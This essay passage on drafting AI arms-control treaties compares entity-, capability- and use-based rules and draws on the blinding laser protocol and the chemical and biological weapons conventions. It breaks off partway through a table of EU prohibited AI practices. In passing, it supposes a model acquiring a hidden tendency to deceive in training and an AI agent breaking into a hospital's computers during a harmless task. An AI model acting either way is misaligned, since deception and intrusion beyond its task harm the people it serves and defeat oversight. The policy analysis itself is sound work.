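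In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that this only delayed the spread of the capability. Such a delay may be enough to justify a capability-based rule in a treaty, provided the treaty also obliges states to use the time.

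### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law attach to large developers rather than to their models or to how customers use those models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper compares AI to banking rather than to pharmaceuticals. A manufacturer's later actions seldom make a drug it has already sold more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much American financial law regulates the institution.

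They argue that if discovering a dangerous ability triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one. This counts heavily against capability-based rules. A rule triggered by spending applies whatever the tests find, so it can require the developer to run the tests and disclose the results.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might own a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each could pass a test on its own, but together they could pose a serious risk.

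Ball and Ramakrishnan think that use-based rules can be even more burdensome than rules on models. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs and services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't easily detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

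If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many developers of those models would fall below the proposal's spending limit, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this problem. They are less worried that a company would split itself up to stay under the limit, because courts already know how to treat related companies as one.

The proposal was meant for American law, so using it in a treaty would raise further difficulties. A government laboratory may have no published accounts, and a billion dollars pays for more engineers in some countries than in others. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million, but that figure excludes much of what a developer spends on research, so two measures of the same project can be far apart. The treaty would have to cover state bodies and define exactly which spending counts.

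American law has moved some way towards placing duties on developers. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), California and New York laws imposing transparency and safety obligations on frontier developers took effect this year. Lawfare describes a proposed self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

### Two sceptical arguments

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy has confused the danger of an AI system with the computing power used to train it. The Ukrainian army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading AI chip. Someone in China has assembled a dataset for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A rule aimed at frontier models or their developers would not cover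 either case.

They also think that US policy on AI exports has been unstable because it never said which harm it was meant to prevent. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework controlling exports of AI chips and model weights. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. Because there was no agreed definition of the danger, the threshold became negotiable. A treaty threshold that doesn't name a harm could become unstable for the same reason.

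Gupta and Reddie would define the weaponisation of AI as "the intentional employment or objective immediate capability" to cause harm, to create a decisive advantage in conflict, or to materially facilitate either. Because of the word "or", a system that can design new pathogens, for example, can qualify on its abilities alone, whatever its developer intended. They exclude systems that would need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model that someone might adapt to find military targets. The definition addresses the objection that small models escape regulation, but it would still cover some legitimate drug research.

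Dodge and Hochberg reject AI treaties altogether. They argue that arms control counts objects and caps their number, but a single model can do legal work, phishing and protein design in one day, and an inspector would find the same inventory whichever task it was doing. They also expect China to sign and then cheat. They want the United States and its allies to deny rivals the chips, manufacturing tools and talent that advanced AI requires. They say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the inventory argument, and that they edited it.

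The inventory argument is strong against a ban on hidden uses but weaker against a limit on training, because Dodge and Hochberg themselves believe that governments can control chips well enough to hold a rival back. If so, a treaty could also use control of chips to limit training. They could correctly reply that export controls don't need the rival's consent, but their own examples of smuggling and of Chinese access through cloud services show that those controls can be evaded too. Their historical cases are mostly violations, such as Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, while Lamberth and Scharre's broader survey includes treaties that were useful even though they held only for a time.

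### Scoring four rules

A drafter can turn these arguments into a series of decisions:

1. Name the harm and the last point at which someone could still prevent it. If punishment afterwards is good enough, the rule can attach to the use. Otherwise it has to attach earlier.
2. Work out who could see a breach at that point. If only the offender could, widen the rule until it covers something that outsiders can observe, or check whether states have their own reasons to comply.
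3. List the lawful activity that the rule now catches. If there is too much, write exemptions or move the rule to a later stage.
4. Check whether the danger comes from a single model or from the way an organisation works. If it comes from the organisation, put the duty on the developer.

The table applies the tests to four possible rules. The scores are judgements, and different wording could change them. In the last column, "good" means the rule catches little lawful activity.

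| Rule | Who can see a breach | How early | Lawful activity caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system may launch nuclear weapons (use) | Poor: people inside the command system | Poor: rivals might find out only at launch | Good: almost none, if warning and planning software stay legal |
| No state may use AI for mass surveillance (use) | Fair: officials, suppliers, sometimes courts and journalists | Poor: usually after the surveillance has begun | Fair: some policing and border control, depending on the definition |
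| Nobody may build or hold a model able to design pathogens (capability) | Fair: the developer and any outside testers | Fair: after training, but possibly before release | Poor: vaccine and drug research, and perhaps many general-purpose models |
| No developer may automate AI research above a set limit (development) | Fair: the developer's staff and any resident inspectors | Good: before the resulting model exists | Poor: much everyday programming, and some safety research |

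The nuclear rule does the least harm to lawful work but is the hardest to check. Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Widening the rule to all software in the command system would not help, because states keep the whole system secret. But the rule is simple, only the nine nuclear-armed states need to accept it, and few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States made a statement on human control over nuclear weapons in 2022. A treaty would be worth having as a shared commitment, although no party could be sure the others were keeping it.

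Mass surveillance looks easier to detect, since it requires cameras, databases and many employees, but getting states to comply is the greater problem. States comply with many weapons agreements because they fear retaliation, but a government that watches its own citizens does no direct harm to the other parties, and they would gain nothing by watching their own citizens in return. Foreign inspectors would also have to look inside the security services, which few states would allow. The rule would therefore depend on national courts and on insiders willing to report violations.

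For pathogens, a rule on use comes too late, because an outbreak may be impossible to contain. A company-based rule would miss small developers, and Gupta and Reddie cite research in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds. The rule therefore has to attach to capability, despite that trigger's poor score for lawful activity. Drafters could improve the score by letting approved laboratories hold such models and banning release to everyone else. They would also need a separate duty to test, so that a developer could not comply simply by not knowing what its model can do.

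A limit on automated research would act earliest, and it suits a company-based rule best. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a large, regulated model to discover a better design, then trains a new model that needs too little computing power to fall under the law. A rule on models would require someone to decide how much of the discovery was the old model's work and how much was human. A rule on the developer could instead limit the share of its research computing that AI systems control without human approval. This limit would still be hard to set, because engineers already use AI for ordinary programming and no clear line separates that from research. The spending threshold might also have to fall over time, because if automated research finds cheaper ways to train models, a developer could do dangerous work on a budget too small for the original treaty to cover.

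## Banning one narrow capability in advance: the blinding laser protocol

Drafters who want to forbid a capability before it spreads have one encouraging precedent. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, a ban on laser weapons meant to blind people permanently, before armies had fielded such weapons widely. The ban applies only if a weapon's designers intended it to do this, and it leaves states free to develop and build such weapons. It is therefore narrower than campaigners suggest when they cite it as proof that states can give up a capability in advance.

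### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others took them for science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four expert meetings on the subject between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and what a laser does to the eye. They also compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. They could not agree whether existing law prohibited deliberate blinding, but most wanted a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

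Many governments stayed indifferent until 1995, when two products were close to sale. At an arms fair in South-East Asia that spring, the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber", whose sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its major applications. In the United States, the army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to detect and jam enemy optics, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

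The American government was the only one to oppose a protocol outright at preparatory talks in January. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. Washington offered to give up this small class of lasers on condition that it kept all the others, including those for targeting, range-finding and communications, which the announcement called vital to the modern military.

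The conference opened in Vienna three weeks later. Its main business was landmines, and the chairman of the laser negotiations set aside only four half-days for them. On 3 October the few states most closely concerned settled the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it as the only possible version. Fifteen states said they would have preferred something stricter. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, although the landmine talks had broken down.

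### What the four articles require

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bars states from using lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind permanently. Much of the argument over the article concerned the word "specifically". France understood it to mean "exclusively", and the United Kingdom would have preferred "primarily". The United States said the ban would cover a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The difference mattered because several new lasers could attack both optics and eyes. The ICRC urged delegates to write the American reading into the text, and they did so with the words about combat functions. The article protects only "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted that limit so that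 lasers for countering optical systems would stay legal.

Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer the weapons to any state or non-state entity. Austria argued for this because a party could otherwise supply a country outside the protocol that might well use them. Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The article doesn't mention production, development or stockpiling, so a party can design, build and store blinding lasers without breaching the protocol as long as it never uses or transfers them.

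Article 2 deals with every other military laser. An early draft would have prohibited using any laser against eyesight as a method of warfare. The United Kingdom and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. Germany suggested prohibiting orders to blind people, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier who did it on his own initiative. The final version requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness, including by training their forces. Some delegates said informally that switching to eye-safe range-finders could count as a precaution. The protocol contains no simple prohibition on deliberately blinding someone with a laser built for another purpose, though Doswald-Beck reads Article 2 as ruling out orders to do so.

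Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". If a soldier aims a laser at a camera and the beam hits a bystander's eyes, the exemption applies. Binoculars are a harder case, since the beam passes through without damaging them and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call this incidental. The European Parliament, however, complained a month later of loopholes for weapons that target optical systems.

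Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, which means a person can't see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. A leading specialist on laser injuries advised against using such a figure. Acuity tests measure how blurred vision is, which suits diseases such as cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. A few delegations still insisted on a number so that they could establish whether someone had violated the protocol. One added that its weapons designers needed one. The test also measures both eyes together, so a weapon that destroyed the sight of only one eye might fall outside the definition.

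### Dazzlers and the problem of purpose

The protocol sets no limit on a laser's power or any other technical property. Lamberth and Scharre think this let states avoid predicting how the technology would evolve, and they describe the result as a ban on an intended use. A ban on every laser "capable of" blinding would also have been unacceptable in 1995, because it would have covered many ordinary range-finders that armies used every day.

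The drawback of a purpose test is clearest with dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people only temporarily. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. Two identical lasers could therefore have different legal status because one manufacturer wanted to dazzle and the other to blind. An investigator would need design documents or test records to tell them apart, and a careful manufacturer would make sure these mentioned only dazzling. In the early 1990s, articles on weapons then under development tended to mention the dazzling and omit the permanent injury. Article 2 still requires precautions when soldiers use a dazzler, but it sets no minimum distance.

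The experts on autonomous weapons did not adopt a purpose test in 2026, but their definition, unlike Article 1, came with no binding ban.

### The record since 1995

The protocol took effect in July 1998. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* counted 111 parties to it in March 2025, compared with 128 parties to the Convention. China joined in 1998 and Russia in 1999, according to the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*. The United States, whose policy had supplied the key phrase, did not join until 2009, and it added an understanding that commanders' decisions under Article 2 should be judged only on the information reasonably available to them at the time. South Korea is party to the Convention but not the protocol, and Iran and North Korea are party to neither.

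Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) called the blinding laser protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. No party had violated it, and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Lamberth and Scharre still judged it a success in 2023.

This record is good but hard to interpret. The protocol does not provide for inspections, and delegates ran out of time to agree even on an Austrian proposal that parties consult each other about compliance. A secret stockpile would not violate the protocol, so the lack of any record of one proves little. Voluntary actions by governments are better evidence. The Pentagon ordered the army to stop the rifle-mounted laser programme on 5 October 1995, eight days before the conference adopted the protocol, although the weapon would probably have remained legal because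 its official purpose was to attack optics. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its product.

The two governments may have been willing to stop because they were losing little. Crootof notes that states knew exactly which capability they were giving up and had other ways to get a similar military result, such as the dazzlers American forces used in Iraq. States also kept the right to kill with lasers, a distinction Crootof calls "morally bizarre" but explainable.

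### Does the precedent transfer to autonomy?

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons, and concludes that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots copied its predecessors too closely. Blinding lasers and landmines are recognisable categories of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and its degree may change from one task to the next.

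The earlier campaigns also had a distinctive injury to show the public. Most people can imagine going blind and dread it, and the ICRC used a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic wound, since a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target. The legal argument for banning them is also weaker. The laser ban rested on the established rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, whereas armies could use some autonomous weapons lawfully, and better technology may make more uses lawful.

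Rosert and Sauer recommended regulating autonomy through a positive duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, which avoids having to define a forbidden category. They wanted campaigners to rely more on human dignity and less on the claim that machines will hit civilians, because engineers might fix that problem. They also suggested that the CCW take decisions by majority vote.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons. It argues that a weapon can be banned without stopping development of the wider technology. After the protocol was adopted in 1995, armies kept developing laser-guided weapons and surgeons began routinely using lasers to correct eyesight. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise restrict only research on technology that is usable exclusively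 for such weapons or explicitly intended for them. Human Rights Watch accepts that blinding lasers are one type of weapon while autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform war, but it argues that this difference makes a ban more urgent.

Crootof replied that the same differences make states less willing to accept a ban. Of a dozen factors that have favoured successful bans, Crootof found that only civil society engagement clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof's argument is more convincing, because the urgency of a ban does not show that governments will agree to it. Human Rights Watch has a better argument about sparing civilian technology, but the line it proposes again depends on purpose, and much autonomy research has several purposes.

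Later replies make more modest claims for the laser protocol. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, acknowledges that no single source is a model and proposes a treaty that combines elements of many. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* argues that regulating autonomy through a duty of human control is difficult but feasible. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* attributes part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic and notes that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after a single failed attempt. On that account, campaigners neglected the precedent of changing forums.

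### A "specifically designed" clause for AI

A drafter could adapt Article 1 as follows: "No party shall use or transfer an AI system specifically designed, as its sole function or as one of its functions, to help make chemical or biological weapons." The table applies this clause to four systems.

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only to make pathogens deadlier | Yes | The training data and the scoring of its answers show the purpose |
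| A model built to find medicines that can also propose poisons | No | Its designers wanted medicines, though a copy retrained to favour toxicity would be covered |
| A frontier model that gives novices real help with a weapon | No | Nobody designed it for that |
| A service that gives a frontier model instructions and tools solely for weapons work | The service, but not the model | Someone designed the service for the purpose |

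The clause works for the narrow model at the top of the table. Purpose may be easier to prove for such a model than for a laser, because the developer has to choose its training data and which answers to reward. Those choices leave records, though the developer holds them and could falsify or delete them.

A ban on systems designed to cause harm doesn't cover a general-purpose model, because its dangerous abilities are by-products of training it to be useful at many tasks. The phrase "one of its functions" doesn't solve this. If "function" means anything the model can do, the clause becomes a capability rule that also covers honest laboratories. If it means only what the developer intended, a company could discover a dangerous ability in testing, release the model anyway and truthfully say that it had designed a general assistant.

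Another gap appears in software security, where a developer may deliberately train a model to find vulnerabilities in order to repair them. The anti-optics lasers of 1995 raised a similar difficulty because the same beam could serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. Governments also want offensive cyber tools much more than they wanted blinding lasers, so the conditions that helped Protocol IV are missing.

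Those conditions are more favourable to banning a model trained solely to design pathogens. Most states have already renounced biological weapons, and they would lose no legitimate research by giving up a model with no other use. But a narrow ban protects people only while the specialised model offers something that a general one doesn't, because a weapons programme could otherwise get the same help from a frontier model.

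Article 2 is the more useful part of the protocol for general-purpose models. It covers lasers that were not designed to blind, and a rule on frontier models would likewise have to cover systems that were not designed for weapons work. An equivalent duty could require developers to take feasible precautions against the use of their models for weapons work, for example by testing models before release and filtering requests. The treaty should list minimum measures, because the word "feasible" alone would let each state decide how much to do. It should also make testing compulsory, because a standard like the American understanding on Article 2 would otherwise excuse a developer that had not checked its models for this risk.

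An AI treaty modelled on the protocol should also ban developing and possessing the systems it covers, which the protocol does not do for blinding lasers. Storing a model built to design pathogens is riskier than storing a laser, because a thief could copy the model's weights and pass them to any number of others. A ban on training or holding such a model would raise the same objection about inspections that defeated the production ban in 1995. It would not affect developers of general-purpose models, because it would cover only systems built for the forbidden purpose.

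## Banning purposes instead of things: the chemical and biological weapons conventions

The chemical and biological weapons conventions apply a test based on the purpose of whoever has the material now, whereas the blinding laser protocol's test depends on what a weapon's designers intended. A plastics factory may keep a tank of phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War. If the owner decides to put the phosgene into shells, it becomes a chemical weapon, even though the gas itself has not changed. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion (the name has no connection with general-purpose AI). It is the closest legal model for AI because states could not ban chemistry or biology outright either.

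### The wording

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It does not list specific germs. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not keep a tonne, because testing does not require that much.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. This requirement makes the test of intent enforceable, because inspectors can check whether a company holds more of a chemical than its business needs.

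The convention permits peaceful purposes such as farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The law enforcement exception lets police use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type drug into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and more than 120 hostages died. Whether this counted as law enforcement was disputed until 2021, when the parties decided by vote that spraying such drugs is not a legitimate police use. An AI treaty with a vague permitted purpose would lead to similar disputes.

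The criterion covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, because the convention defines a toxic chemical by its effect. Any chemical qualifies if its action on living processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, whatever its origin or method of production. The convention defines precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals, just as broadly. Attacks have therefore breached the convention even when the chemical used was not on its lists. No Novichok nerve agent was listed when one poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 (the parties added them the next year), and chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on towns, is still not listed.

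For shells and other munitions, the convention uses the narrower test of the laser protocol and covers those "specifically designed" to do harm with toxic chemicals. This is sensible because a gas shell, unlike a drum of chlorine, has no civilian use. An AI treaty could likewise apply a design test to software built solely for weapons work and a purpose test to the general models that software is built on.

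### Lists that give inspectors something to count

Inspectors can't tell where to look from a ban on purposes alone. The convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals roughly by their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare (UK government guidance, 2016). The schedules are for verification, under Article II, and don't define what a chemical weapon is.

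Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, a country may have no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For all other chemicals covered by the convention, the duties depend on annual quantities. The inspection thresholds below come from *Thresholds*, a page by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). They are generally ten times the declaration thresholds.

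| Category | Site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

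The last row is the most interesting for AI. These plants make nothing on the lists, but according to the British guidance, their versatile equipment makes them relevant, so they face inspection because of what they could make. The convention bans by purpose but inspects partly by capability, so an honest company has to fill in forms and admit inspectors even when no one has accused it of anything.

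### Twelve tonnes of thiodiglycol

Ink makers and textile dyers use thiodiglycol as a solvent. It is also one chemical step from mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. HSA, Ireland's workplace safety regulator, lists it as a Schedule 2 precursor, so facilities must declare it above one tonne and are subject to inspection above ten.

| Situation | Declaration | Routine inspection | Lawful? |
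|---|---|---|---|
| An ink maker uses 800 kg a year | No | No | Yes |
| An ink maker uses 6 tonnes a year | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ink maker uses 12 tonnes a year | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| The same ink maker also has 40 tonnes in store that no order explains | Yes | Possible | Doubtful, because the quantity doesn't fit the purpose |
| A group keeps 800 kg to make mustard gas | No | No | No |

The thresholds determine who has to report, not whether a stock is legal. The group in the last row possesses a chemical weapon even though its stock is too small to declare. The company using 12 tonnes does nothing wrong as long as it declares them.

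An inspector checks that the declaration is accurate and that the site's activities are consistent with the convention. Suppose the company's recipe needs 50 kg of thiodiglycol for each tonne of ink. Twelve tonnes should then produce 240 tonnes of ink. If the sales records show only 160 tonnes, four tonnes of thiodiglycol are missing, and the company has to show where they went. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as spoiled batches, but the inspector can ask about the missing four tonnes without having to prove anything about intentions.

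The count covers only what a site produces, processes or consumes in a year, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025). It therefore misses a warehouse that only stores thiodiglycol, though states must separately report their imports and exports.

Courts have also had to judge the intentions of people who sold this chemical. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold more than a thousand tonnes of it to Iraq, which used it to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes because it found that he had known what the chemical was for. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it could not establish that he had known of any genocidal intent. A court can therefore establish purpose from trade and correspondence, but in this case it did so about twenty years after the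 sales.

### The record of the chemical convention

Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of them. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW also inspected about 240 industrial sites a year. I know of no other treaty that has removed a whole declared class of weapons under international inspection.

 

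Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine, and the parties suspended its voting rights in 2021. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had regained its voting rights by July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Similarly, Libya's new government declared hidden mustard gas after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011.

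Russia is the other main case. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) links them to the Novichok used in England in 2018 and to a chemical believed to have killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies involvement in both.

Routine inspections uncovered none of this. The evidence came from victims or from a change of government, although OPCW experts had doubted Syria's declaration for years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger tool in the convention, the challenge inspection. Any party can request one, it can start within 12 hours of notice, and the accused state can't refuse it. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Inspections of declared industry still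 make cheating somewhat harder, because a cheat must either falsify a factory's accounts or build a separate supply chain, but they can't show that a country has no secret stock.

### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention uses almost the same criterion as the Chemical Weapons Convention but has no inspectorate. Its permanent staff is a support unit of four people. States exchange voluntary reports, consult each other about suspicions, and can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

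The Soviet Union, one of the three states that keep the convention's official text, built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime, a quantity that no vaccine research could justify. The plant would have failed the quantity test, but nobody had the right to inspect it. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. Defectors revealed the programme, beginning in 1989, and Russia's president acknowledged it in 1992.

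States were already trying to add verification. A group of experts studied possible methods and reported in 1993. The BWC Special Conference (1994) noted that technical questions remained, including the "identity of agents, types and quantities", and set up negotiations on a binding protocol. The draft in BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required states to send declarations to a new organisation, but much of the wording was not yet agreed. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information, and American officials also argued that the inspections would not catch cheats. The officials' objection has some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a weapons maker can destroy a culture and regrow it from a tiny sample.

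Formal talks on verification resumed only after 2022, when a review conference created a working group that decides by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed another group to develop verification measures, possibly binding ones, and report to the review conference after next, which is due around 2032. The working group could not agree on a final report at its December 2025 session. By August 2026 delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), though the United States was questioning the words "legally-binding".

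The automatic transcript from the United Nations records a Dutch proposal that month that future talks on verification follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", then equipment and means of delivery. The working group accepted this compromise, which bears directly on the criterion. More than thirty years after the special conference, states have agreed to discuss how to check quantities but have not yet agreed on a method. Even success at the last scheduled session would lead only to more talks on verification. That session opened on 7 December 2026 with the report still unfinished, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

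The importance of the missing inspectors is debatable. Wasil and colleagues conclude that their absence has undermined the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) agrees that the convention lacks verification but credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Both may be right. A ban on purposes can make a weapon disreputable, and most governments never much wanted biological weapons, but the Soviet case shows that such a ban does little to stop a government that has decided to cheat.

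### What an AI version would need

A clause modelled on the two conventions might read: "No party shall develop, hold or transfer an AI model intended to help make chemical or biological weapons, or one whose training, tools or pattern of use has no justification for other purposes." Unlike the "specifically designed" clause, this would cover a weapons programme that downloads an ordinary frontier model. The company that made the model and a hospital running an identical copy would not be in breach.

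"Types" has a workable counterpart for AI models. A chemical's type is its molecule, and a model's type could be the data and rewards that developers used in further training, whether someone has removed its refusals, and what it is connected to. A general model that answers students' questions needs no special explanation. A copy that is trained further on unpublished data about how pathogens spread and connected to a DNA synthesiser needs one, though some vaccine laboratories would have a good explanation for it.

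"Quantities" is much harder to apply to AI. An ink maker uses up its thiodiglycol, so a surplus is suspicious, but running a model does not use it up. The same file can serve both a hospital and a weapons programme, and copying it costs almost nothing, so counting copies would reveal very little. Drafters would have to count something that does get used up, such as computing time, specialist data or laboratory supplies. An inspector could then compare a company's computing on pathogen design with its declared research, much as the ink inspector compares solvent with sales.

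That comparison works only if misuse needs a lot of computing, and it may not. In the drug-discovery experiment that Gupta and Reddie cite, the software produced its potentially lethal compounds in under six hours on a company's own server, which would not show up in an annual total. In this respect AI is more like biology than chemistry, because a germ can also multiply from a sample too small to count, and states have never agreed on thresholds in biology.

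Enforcement would therefore depend more on evidence of intent. Some of it would be familiar from the van Anraat case: contracts, correspondence, payments, and staff who also work for a weapons laboratory. Software can add training records, the instructions given to a model, and logs of what people asked it. But whoever runs the model controls those records, and there may be none for a stolen or downloaded copy. Purposes can also change faster than with chemicals. Turning solvent into mustard gas takes a reactor and time, while a user can switch a research assistant to weapons work by typing a new request. An inspection that finds no weapons work is therefore weak evidence of how the model will be used even a month later.

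A treaty could require holders of listed types of model to keep records and justify what they do, with missing records counting against them. The wording of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this, since its ban already depends on whether a justification exists. Such a duty would be absurd if it applied to every AI user, which is one reason to have lists. Verification is a separate problem, because inspectors would need to examine the records without taking a company's secrets.

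The chemical convention also has a provision for dangerous by-products. A plant that unavoidably produces a Schedule 1 chemical while making something lawful does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is no more than 3% of total output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. The dangerous abilities of frontier AI models are also by-products. The 3% limit has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a model's knowledge can't be measured as a share of output, but the other conditions would transfer. A developer could keep its model if it declared the dangerous ability and let outsiders examine it.

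The criterion can't deal with harm that nobody intends. Chemicals have no aims of their own, so the drafters of the 1972 and 1992 conventions needed to consider only people's purposes. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while pursuing a harmless task, its owner may have had a peaceful purpose and used an ordinary type of model. Preventing that would require a capability-based rule.

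## Writing a list of prohibited uses

The chemical and biological weapons conventions ban everything in their field that lacks a permitted purpose. A prohibited-use list instead leaves every use of AI legal unless an entry names it. This suits a technology with many harmless uses, but any harmful use that the wording misses stays legal too. A drafter has to decide what each entry forbids, whom it binds, what intent or knowledge it requires, which exceptions it allows, and who may add entries later.

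### The existing lists

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is probably the most detailed binding list of prohibited AI uses. It originally had eight entries (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more, points (ba) and (bb).

| Point | Practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
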